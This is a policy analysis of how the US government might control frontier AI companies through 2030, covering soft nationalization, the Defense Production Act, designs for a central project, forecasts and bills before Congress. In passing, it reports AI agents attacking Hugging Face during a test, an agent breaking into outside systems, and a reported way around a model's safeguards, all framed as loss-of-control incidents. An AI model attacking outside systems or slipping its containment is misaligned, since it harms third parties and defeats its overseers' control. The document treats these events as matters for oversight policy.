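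The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning could prevent that. But the public statements don't say who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

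American officials can also only pass on what companies tell them. If the news is as slow to arrive as it was after the Medicare breach, Chinese officials could discover a break-in before American officials hear of it.

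## How much control could a government take over AI companies?

A government that isn't satisfied with what AI companies choose to tell it can take more control. The mildest way is to become a customer and write conditions into the contract. The government can also require reports and tests, withhold chips or export licenses, order a company to prioritize government work, or buy shares. At the extreme, it can take over a whole company, or start its own project and claim the chips that private developers need.

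A government's control over a company doesn't depend much on ownership. The US government's stake in Intel came without a board seat. It owned no part of Anthropic, but one letter it sent the company cut off every customer's access to two models.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the researchers Cheng and Katzke described "soft nationalization", in which the state gains more and more control over AI companies through many separate powers, without owning them. They assume that the US government puts its military and technological lead ahead of almost everything else. As AI matters more to that lead, each new worry, such as a Chinese breakthrough, gives officials a reason to use another power. Officials will tend to pick the mildest combination of powers that addresses the worry, so state control grows over the years without anyone deciding to nationalize the industry.

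Cheng and Katzke think a full takeover is unlikely because it would be very hard to carry out and might destroy the lead it was meant to protect. American officials mostly credit private competition for that lead. Some of the biggest developers also belong to companies like Google, whose AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business.

Price has become a stronger argument against nationalizing AI companies since 2024. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and OpenAI alone would cost about $850 billion at its latest valuation, roughly the Pentagon's regular annual budget. A president can't simply seize a company in an emergency, either. Harry Truman tried this with the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and lost in the Supreme Court because Congress hadn't authorized it.

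"Soft nationalization" is a loose term, as Cheng and Katzke have conceded for the milder powers on their list. Drugmakers need licenses and accept inspections, and nobody calls them nationalized. But the list is a useful way to check how far the American government has gone:

| Group of powers | Used on AI companies by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Partly: voluntary tests by CAISI and the NSA |
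| Management, such as board seats | No |
| Contracts and joint projects | Yes: classified work with at least eight companies |
| Limits on development | Reporting only, and that ended in January 2025 |
| Limits on customers | Yes: the June ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models |
| Limits on uses | Hardly: the Pentagon has pressed suppliers to drop theirs |
| Limits on computing | Mostly abroad: export controls on chips |
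| Rules for staff | Partly: clearances for classified work |
| Control of research findings | Informally: companies consulted officials before disclosing cryptographic weaknesses |
| Cybersecurity rules | Mostly through contracts |
| Containment rules | Voluntary: the September accord |
| Shareholdings | In chipmaking only |
| Special taxes and profit rules | Not on developers; a tariff covers some chips |

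Congress could fill some of the gaps. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, members of both parties introduced a bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

The record supports Cheng and Katzke's view that officials would combine many partial powers. It fits less well with the idea that those powers build up steadily, because Trump scrapped Biden's reporting requirement and nothing equally binding has replaced it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that control will grow in stages. The government would first gain access to information about what companies are doing, then set conditions on releases, and then tie the companies into its own operations. It would consider a takeover only if those steps failed or a crisis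 hit. In practice, the stages have come out of order. Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude by 2024, and the government cut off two models about 17 months after it stopped requiring companies to report on their training.

That June cutoff was the strongest power the government had openly used on an AI developer, and its legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Commerce probably relied on a kind of letter that imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. The cutoff was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and American export law hasn't traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to change that. Anthropic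 complied within hours, before any court could decide whether the government had the power to order the cutoff.

Cloud companies may give officials another way to influence AI developers. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, reportedly told officials about a method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks called the flaw grave, while Anthropic said it exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. A developer will find it harder to resist a regulator when its main computing supplier is also applying pressure.

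### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the armed forces during the Korean War. The original law let a president requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also covers "allocation", meaning control over who gets materials, services and facilities.
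- Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the country needs for its defense.
- Title VII includes definitions and several smaller powers, such as arranging voluntary agreements among companies. Biden used this part to collect information from AI developers.

Presidents have used the Act for much more than weapons. Truman's government rationed copper and aluminum under it, and both Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. In October 2026 the administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). It had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, published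 by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. An AI company will struggle to argue that its frontier models are unrelated to national defense if coal plants qualify.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, says that what a president could order an AI company to do depends largely on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The Act clearly lets the government go ahead of other customers for an existing product, but it is much less clear that a president can make a company build something it has never sold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, raises the more drastic possibility that the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model.

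| Order | Would the Act allow it? |
|---|---|
| Report on training, tests and security | Probably; Biden required this |
| Serve the government before other customers | Yes; this is routine in defense purchasing |
| Sell an existing model without limits on its use | Disputed, though the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government |
| Retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks | Doubtful; this looks like a new product and raises free speech questions |
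| Give up computing power to a government project | Perhaps on a literal reading, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War |

Model weights fall somewhere in the middle. Commerce Department rules generally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A company that sells only online access could argue that it doesn't supply weights, but that argument would be weaker if the company already installs its models on government computers. A president must also find that a material is scarce before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. Scarcity is easy to show for AI chips but much harder to show for weights, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

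The government could use the Act to influence research through chips, funding and demands for information. Ordering scientists to pursue a particular line of research would be harder to defend, although the law's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

Violating an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and ask a court to intervene. A threat can therefore work without an order, though Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February did not work. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

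Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Officials were still announcing projects under it in October, so they evidently consider those powers available. A House bill, which the responsible committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the powers to 2031 but limit Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president can declare a national emergency, which weakens that limit.

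### Protection against theft

A government may also gain control by helping a company to guard its models. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
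| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Level 5 probably requires state help because an attacker with a billion dollars can go beyond hacking over the internet and recruit an employee, threaten an employee's relatives abroad or tamper with equipment before delivery. A company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's contacts with foreign spies. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends classified threat warnings for AI companies, better staff vetting and public money for security that companies can't justify commercially. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, but the argument doesn't rely on trusting them.

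Vetting would change who could work at a frontier company. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, and holders must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says a large fraction of researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals. It considers this a serious espionage risk, but it also means a strict clearance rule could remove much of the workforce. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff handling model weights might exclude the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

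At guarded sites, researchers would leave their phones at the door, know less about one another's projects and need permission to publish. The most secure computers would have no connection to the internet, so a model kept on them couldn't also serve the public. A company might end up with one set of models for customers and a stronger, secret set for itself and the government. That would make theft harder, but it would also prevent outside researchers from studying the models that matter most.

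The government would then decide who could do the company's most important work. The US government revoked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. An AI safety researcher who objected to a government project might reasonably fear the same treatment.

### Designs for a central project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission recommended long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for what those companies needed.

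Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how such a project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They conclude that the companies should do the technical work and that the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security, should supervise. Most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such fast-moving research day to day.

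They would secure the research before speeding it up, because faster progress at a poorly guarded company also helps whoever is stealing from it. They say the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier companies. That is plausible, but the claim rests largely on interviews and reported breaches, and readers can't check it properly because they redacted parts of the report. Many data center components come from China, and replacing those suppliers could take years.

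Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea or likely to happen. Her paper asks how to make one less dangerous and proposes seven features:

1. Staff report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a listed ability appears.
2. Agreed danger signs trigger a pause, and the project can't resume until its staff have made a convincing case that it is safe.
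3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, must approve the most important steps.
4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the dangers.
5. A division for foreign affairs follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights or a threatened attack.
6. A research program develops ways to verify an international agreement.
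7. The board sets limits on how far AI systems may take over the research.

Under the pause rules, even a junior member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. Toyota uses a similar rule on its assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but a false alarm would delay training by perhaps an hour, while ignoring a real alarm could be disastrous.

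| | The commission | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Reach AGI first | Keep a secure lead over China | Reduce the dangers of a project |
| Who pays | Congress, through contracts | Investors for AI development; the government for security, control and oversight | Left open |
| Who can stop the work | No provision | A chain of command yet to be designed | Staff briefly; the board or the president for longer |
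| Approach to China | Race it | Disrupt its AI projects | Prepare for crises and possible agreements |

Of the three, only Hastings-Woodhouse explains in any detail how the project would stop. This is a serious omission in the other two, because a government that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China will find it very hard to pause. Her board only partly solves this problem. Trump fired members of several independent agencies in 2025, and a president who wanted to continue might do the same to a board that voted for a pause.

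### Public ownership without a race

Schneier and Sanders's case for nationalization, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, rests on the companies' finances and has little to do with China. They argue that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and developers of open models give away competing models that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on the companies, the government could take them over instead of letting them collapse.

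Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company in two. A national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would develop the models. Public bodies resembling water or electricity utilities would run them and charge for access. The laboratory could then publish its work, refuse advertising and train fewer huge models, since it wouldn't have to impress investors. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though none produces frontier models.

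This plan avoids the biggest practical obstacle to a takeover, the purchase price, because a failed company costs much less than a thriving one. But it depends on a collapse that hasn't happened, and running the companies would still be expensive. Schneier and Sanders put the entire federal research portfolio at $200 billion a year, less than a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026.

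### Objections to a takeover

The most serious objection to a takeover is that it would concentrate power. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and money. A government laboratory would not have that independence. Harris and Harris recognize the danger and want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody can use superintelligence unchecked. But that chain is a poor model, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

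Private ownership also concentrates power, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But a company has to obey courts and regulators it doesn't control, while a secret government project might answer mainly to the president who ordered it. Congress could require independent inspectors and regular reports to its committees, but it would have to do so before the project became too important to stop.

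A takeover could also drive away the people who make the companies valuable. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels, where most salaries are capped at about $200,000, and accept that some employees would leave. Those employees might go to a private competitor or another country and take their knowledge with them. According to the Cairo Review, China faces the same problem, since Beijing could seize its leading developers but would risk losing the researchers and slowing the work. Keeping the companies as contractors, as Harris and Harris suggest, would protect salaries but not the jobs of foreigners who couldn't get clearances.

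It is harder to say whether a central project would speed up the race between countries. The project would end competition among American developers if it absorbed all of them, and it could set a single standard for when to pause. But it would give Beijing more reason to hurry, especially if it included attacks on Chinese AI projects.

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States began it largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

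## What policies are likely by 2030?

By 2030 the United States will probably have a law that makes the largest AI developers report dangerous incidents and accept outside checks. A rule requiring officials to approve each new model is less likely, and a government takeover is less likely still. Forecasters have studied a takeover much more carefully than ordinary legislation, so their estimates for it are the most reliable.

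### A forecast of government-led AI

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a structured forecast of whether the US government will build advanced AI itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked at places including the Pentagon, the CIA and the government divisions of two AI companies.

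The workshop followed a method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Participants made private forecasts, then saw everyone else's numbers and reasons, discussed them and forecast again. The organizers averaged the final answers and didn't push for consensus.

The question was who would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes research on better algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, a tester could check this by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who didn't know which teams had used it rated the work equally good.

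A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop training and gets the finished model to use as it likes. A project would not qualify if the president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, or if a law only made the company hand over the finished model. No publicly known government action toward AI companies in 2026 would meet this test, including the June ban on two of Anthropic's models.

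On average, participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10. They divided it among five routes that can't overlap:

| Route | Chance |
|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One company does it under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory does it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a company's project partway through | 4% |
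| The government legally compels a company to do it | 3% |
| Total | 34% |

Only nationalization and compulsion, which together account for 7 points, clearly involve an unwilling company. Participants expected the government to prefer gentler methods, partly on principle and partly because it needs the companies' staff.

The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. That gap doesn't mean much with so few people, since one expert moving from 20% to 80% would raise the experts' average by 12 points. Good forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions up to a year ahead, but there is little evidence about who does better over a decade. Participants were also very uncertain. On average, they gave a 90% range of 11% to 61% for the answer a perfectly rational and informed forecaster would give.

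Historical data suggests a higher probability. The organizers gave participants data on 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs, with the other groups in between. A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59%. Participants barely changed their forecasts after seeing this.

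They were probably right not to follow the model. The organizers had included expensive projects because a government can usually afford more than any one company. They set the threshold at 0.1% of US GDP, now about $30 billion, but four technology companies planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026.

The 34% is also conditional on someone in the United States building the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. If the chance of that is 70%, the chance that it happens and the government leads the project is 0.34 × 0.70, or about 24%. If the chance is 50%, the result is 17%. The forecast doesn't cover cases where a Chinese developer builds one first.

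A project that finished in 2034 would count toward the 34% estimate, so that figure isn't a forecast for 2030. Participants thought that fast progress would make a government project less likely, because officials might not organize one in time. The arrival of AIR-10 before 2030 would therefore be a reason to go below 34%, while a frightening Chinese advance would be a reason to go above it.

Workshop participants gave the armed forces or intelligence agencies a 46% chance of controlling such a project, and a civilian department such as Energy a 54% chance. Multiplying 46% by 34% gives about a 16% chance that an AIR-10 would be built under military or intelligence control, subject to the same condition.

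### The odds of a takeover

In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any US AI company before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Bettors on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 37% in March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and 40% by June (Octagon AI).

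These forecasts cover different lengths of time, so it helps to convert them to yearly rates. If the chance over *T* years is *P* and the risk is the same every year, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

Metaculus' 20% covered about 3.1 years, or roughly 7% a year. Kalshi's 40% covered about 3.5 years, or roughly 14% a year. Kalshi bettors thought a takeover was about twice as likely in a given year as Metaculus forecasters did.

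Some of that difference may be noise. Only 419 contracts had ever been traded in the Kalshi market, and each pays $1 to whoever is right, so the total at stake was about $400. The price fell nine points on April 16 and rose nine points two days later for no apparent reason, and one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have caused both moves.

The rules for settling the questions matter even more. Kalshi pays out if the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project, so taking over a bankrupt startup with 30 employees might be enough. In the workshop, a takeover counted only if it produced the first AIR-10. But the workshop's most likely route, a consortium that companies join willingly, might not count as taking control on Kalshi. Either event could happen without the other, so a person could consistently believe both numbers or reject both.

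A looser definition of nationalization can raise the forecast a lot. On Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024), the forecast chance of "soft nationalization" of a frontier company was 75% in October 2025. Only three people had made a forecast, and they could reasonably have interpreted the term differently. On a more precise Metaculus question, the forecast was 36% that the government would require security clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028.

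*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasting in this field relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. Forecasts may therefore agree because they share assumptions, and averaging them won't correct for this.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Two well-known essays predicted that the US government would be closely involved in developing advanced AI before 2030. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a close partnership between the government and the leading American developer by 2027. In Anderson-Samways and Delaney's summary of the scenario, the government would control key decisions about training and deployment.

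Neither deadline has passed, but both forecasts look right about the direction of policy. When Aschenbrenner wrote, American officials had never openly restricted a model. In 2026 they exerted some control over deployment, by restricting or delaying three models, and reportedly a little over research, by asking companies to pause research on cryptography.

The prediction of a partnership looks much less accurate so far. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and spread its classified work among eight other companies. There is also no known government AGI project. Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to prove wrong, though, because he wrote "some form of", and a generous reader could count a large enough set of contracts.

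| Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: a government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | More government control, but no known project | Too early; right direction |
| *AI 2027*: close partnership with the leading developer | 2027 | Some control over releases; a lawsuit with Anthropic | Too early; half right |
| Metaculus: 0.1% for licenses to train large models | End of 2025 | Neither the US nor California required them | Right, but easy |
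| Metaculus: 3% for federal stakes in selected chip companies | End of 2025 | No stake in another major chipmaker appears to have followed | Probably right, but easy |

The question on licenses, Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), opened the day after OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate. The 0.1% forecast comes from November 2025, when the deadline was weeks away and no such law was close to passing. Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, so 0.1% earned a score of 0.000001, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast from summer 2023, when licensing was under active discussion, would be a much better test of skill.

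Metaculus' *Will the US government acquire stock* (2025) has the same weakness. It opened on September 29, 2025, a month after the government agreed to buy a tenth of Intel. By then it was too late to test whether forecasters would have predicted that surprising deal, and the question could only test whether they expected another such deal soon.

Earlier forecasts look less accurate. In summer 2025 the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 56% chance that the United States would introduce new or wider controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights that year. By early December its estimate was down to 10%. The November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely is the kind of measure the crowd had in mind, so the forecasters may have expected the right policy too early. The same crowd correctly gave almost no chance of a federal law regulating AI by the end of 2025.

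None of these questions covered Anthropic's supply-chain designation or the June ban, the government's two harshest actions against an AI company in 2026. Forecasters can only put odds on events that somebody has thought to ask about, and officials in this field have tended to repurpose old powers.

### The main bill in Congress

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in the 2025–26 session (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The October Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers is one of the narrower ones. The main proposal for replacing voluntary testing is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on July 23 with four colleagues, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

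Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's old order, must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
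- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a private verifier, licensed by the government, that can see its unredacted records at any time.

The FRONTIER Act would require licenses for the verifiers who inspect AI models, but not for the models themselves. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or the company's own use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million for a single violation lasting 90 days.

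"Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face, because the bill counts loss of control as a critical incident and covers internal testing. But the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have struggled to justify an emergency order unless officials expected something far worse to follow.

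The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls to impose improvised bans like the one in June, which Commerce justified by the risk of the models reaching the wrong people abroad. A company restricted for that reason would not get a proper hearing.

Another weakness is that the companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, and some have approved false accounts to keep a client. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers are independent. Licensing would also help discourage verifiers from favoring their clients, because they would lose their business if they lost their license.

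Outside groups were fairly positive. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" but still wanted some changes. Purser had worried about an earlier draft that would have overridden more state law.

### The rival proposals

On June 2, the day Trump signed his order on testing, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan that accepts mandatory testing. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would make the final decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

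Under the plan, if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would protect companies from bureaucratic delays, but it would also let Congress turn mandatory testing into a formality by underfunding CAISI.

OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". Seven weeks after the proposal, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a narrow reading of that phrase would exclude such an incident. The plan would partly address this gap with regular outside assessments of how companies use strong models internally and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

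Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that evaluators wouldn't need a license under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary act first and the company appeal afterward. Anthropic's preference for going to court first is understandable after its experience in 2026, but a judge who needed two weeks to understand the evidence would be too slow if a model's weights were about to go online. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill.

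A more modest approach would give CAISI a secure legal basis and more money. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June draft, would authorize $20 million a year, about twice CAISI's budget in mid-2025, and let the office pay competitive salaries to up to 15 experts. Testing would stay voluntary, the office would have no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants at least $84 million a year, the same sum that Rosen and Covino proposed, and direct access to senior officials. With $20 million, the office could keep running but could hardly test every important model in the 30 days that Trump's order allows.

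In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban would be hard to define, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

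| Proposal | Testing | Can officials stop a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Required; licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | Yes, for up to 45 or 90 days at a time | Introduced in July |
| OpenAI's plan | Required; CAISI tests before release | No | Company proposal, June |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators without licenses | Only with a court's agreement | Leaked in October; Anthropic is revising it |
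| House Science draft | Voluntary | No | Committee draft, June |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Less relevant under a ban | Yes; it bans whole types of AI | Introduced in September |

Senators were also negotiating a tougher bill in September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

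The hardest issue to negotiate may be how far federal law should override state law. California, New York and Illinois already require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act and both companies' proposals would all override state laws to some extent. Companies want a single set of rules. States have reason to oppose this unless the federal law is at least as strong as their own, because Congress could later weaken it and leave them with nothing to fall back on.

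### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take over in January 2027. Every bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so the sponsors will have to start again. Some already have, including two Democrats and a Republican who published an outline for a broad AI safety law on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

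The new majority can investigate without Trump's help. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both. They could demand the unpublished testing framework or ask which models the administration has held back. In 2027, the public may learn more about the current system through subpoenas than through agencies' voluntary disclosures.

Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and until Trump leaves office in January 2029, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

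Trump has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, and Congress has refused him twice. Democrats could offer him a limited override in exchange for audits, incident reports and an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act contains roughly this trade. Trump might refuse because he dislikes anything that could slow American companies down. Democrats might also prefer to wait until 2029, when a president of their own party could sign a stronger law.

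The Super Intelligence Force's report will offer an early clue, and it is due by February 12 if the group's 120-day deadline runs from its first official meeting, on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of cyber risks, biological risks and "model control and accountability", and that the meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The administration also wants the group to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A report that recommends voluntary standards and a federal override would fit both accounts.

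### Four policy packages

American policy at the start of 2030 will probably resemble one of four packages. If more than one fits, the one with the most government control counts. The percentages are the author's own estimates.

| Package on January 1, 2030 | Events that would favor it | Author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary testing.** Companies submit models by agreement, and officials use export controls or contracts when they want more. | The February report recommends only voluntary standards; Congress deadlocks over state laws; CAISI gets a small budget increase. | 30% |
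| **Audits and emergency orders.** A law requires reports and outside checks, and probably lets officials suspend a model in an emergency. | Sponsors reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in early 2027 with Senate partners; Trump says he would sign a bill that overrides state laws. | 40% |
| **Approval before release.** The most capable models need permission, or a law bans some of them. | An AI-assisted attack kills people; the Senate's blocking power survives negotiation; the next president campaigns on licensing. | 20% |
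| **Government direction.** Officials control training at a leading developer or run a central project. | China takes a clear lead; Congress funds a project; a president invokes the Defense Production Act to claim computing power. | 10% |

The estimates start from the chance that Congress passes a binding law on frontier models. It passed none in the four years from 2023 to 2026. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives about a 38% chance (3 in 8) of a law in the next three years.

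That is too low, because the rule ignores what changed in 2026. AI agents broke into outside systems, voters elected a Congress more willing to regulate, and OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal rules. A 40% chance of a law before Trump leaves office seems reasonable, as does a 40% chance in 2029 if he hasn't signed one. Together they give a 64% chance (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40). About 4 of those points cover futures in which the government also directs development, which leaves 60% for audits and approval combined.

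Audits make up most of the 60% because they have sponsors in both parties and resemble laws that three states already have. Requiring approval before release would probably take a disaster or a new president, since Trump's June order specifically ruled out licensing. It still gets 20% because senators have drafted a power to block releases and the administration has been doing something similar informally. Only a few points of that 20% are for a ban, though a deadly accident caused by an AI system would raise that share quickly.

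The 10% estimate for government direction is much lower than the odds on Kalshi or Metaculus. Those markets might count a brief takeover of a small company, while this package requires the government to still control a leading developer in 2030. A takeover would also be expensive, and officials got much of what they wanted in 2026 without one. The workshop's 34% is a reason not to go below 10%, especially since companies might willingly join a government-led consortium.

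If Trump leaves office without signing a law, the chance of having one by 2030 drops from 64% to 40%, and voluntary testing becomes the most likely package. If he signs the FRONTIER Act or a similar law in 2027, voluntary testing becomes very unlikely, and the main uncertainty is whether a later Congress adds an approval requirement.
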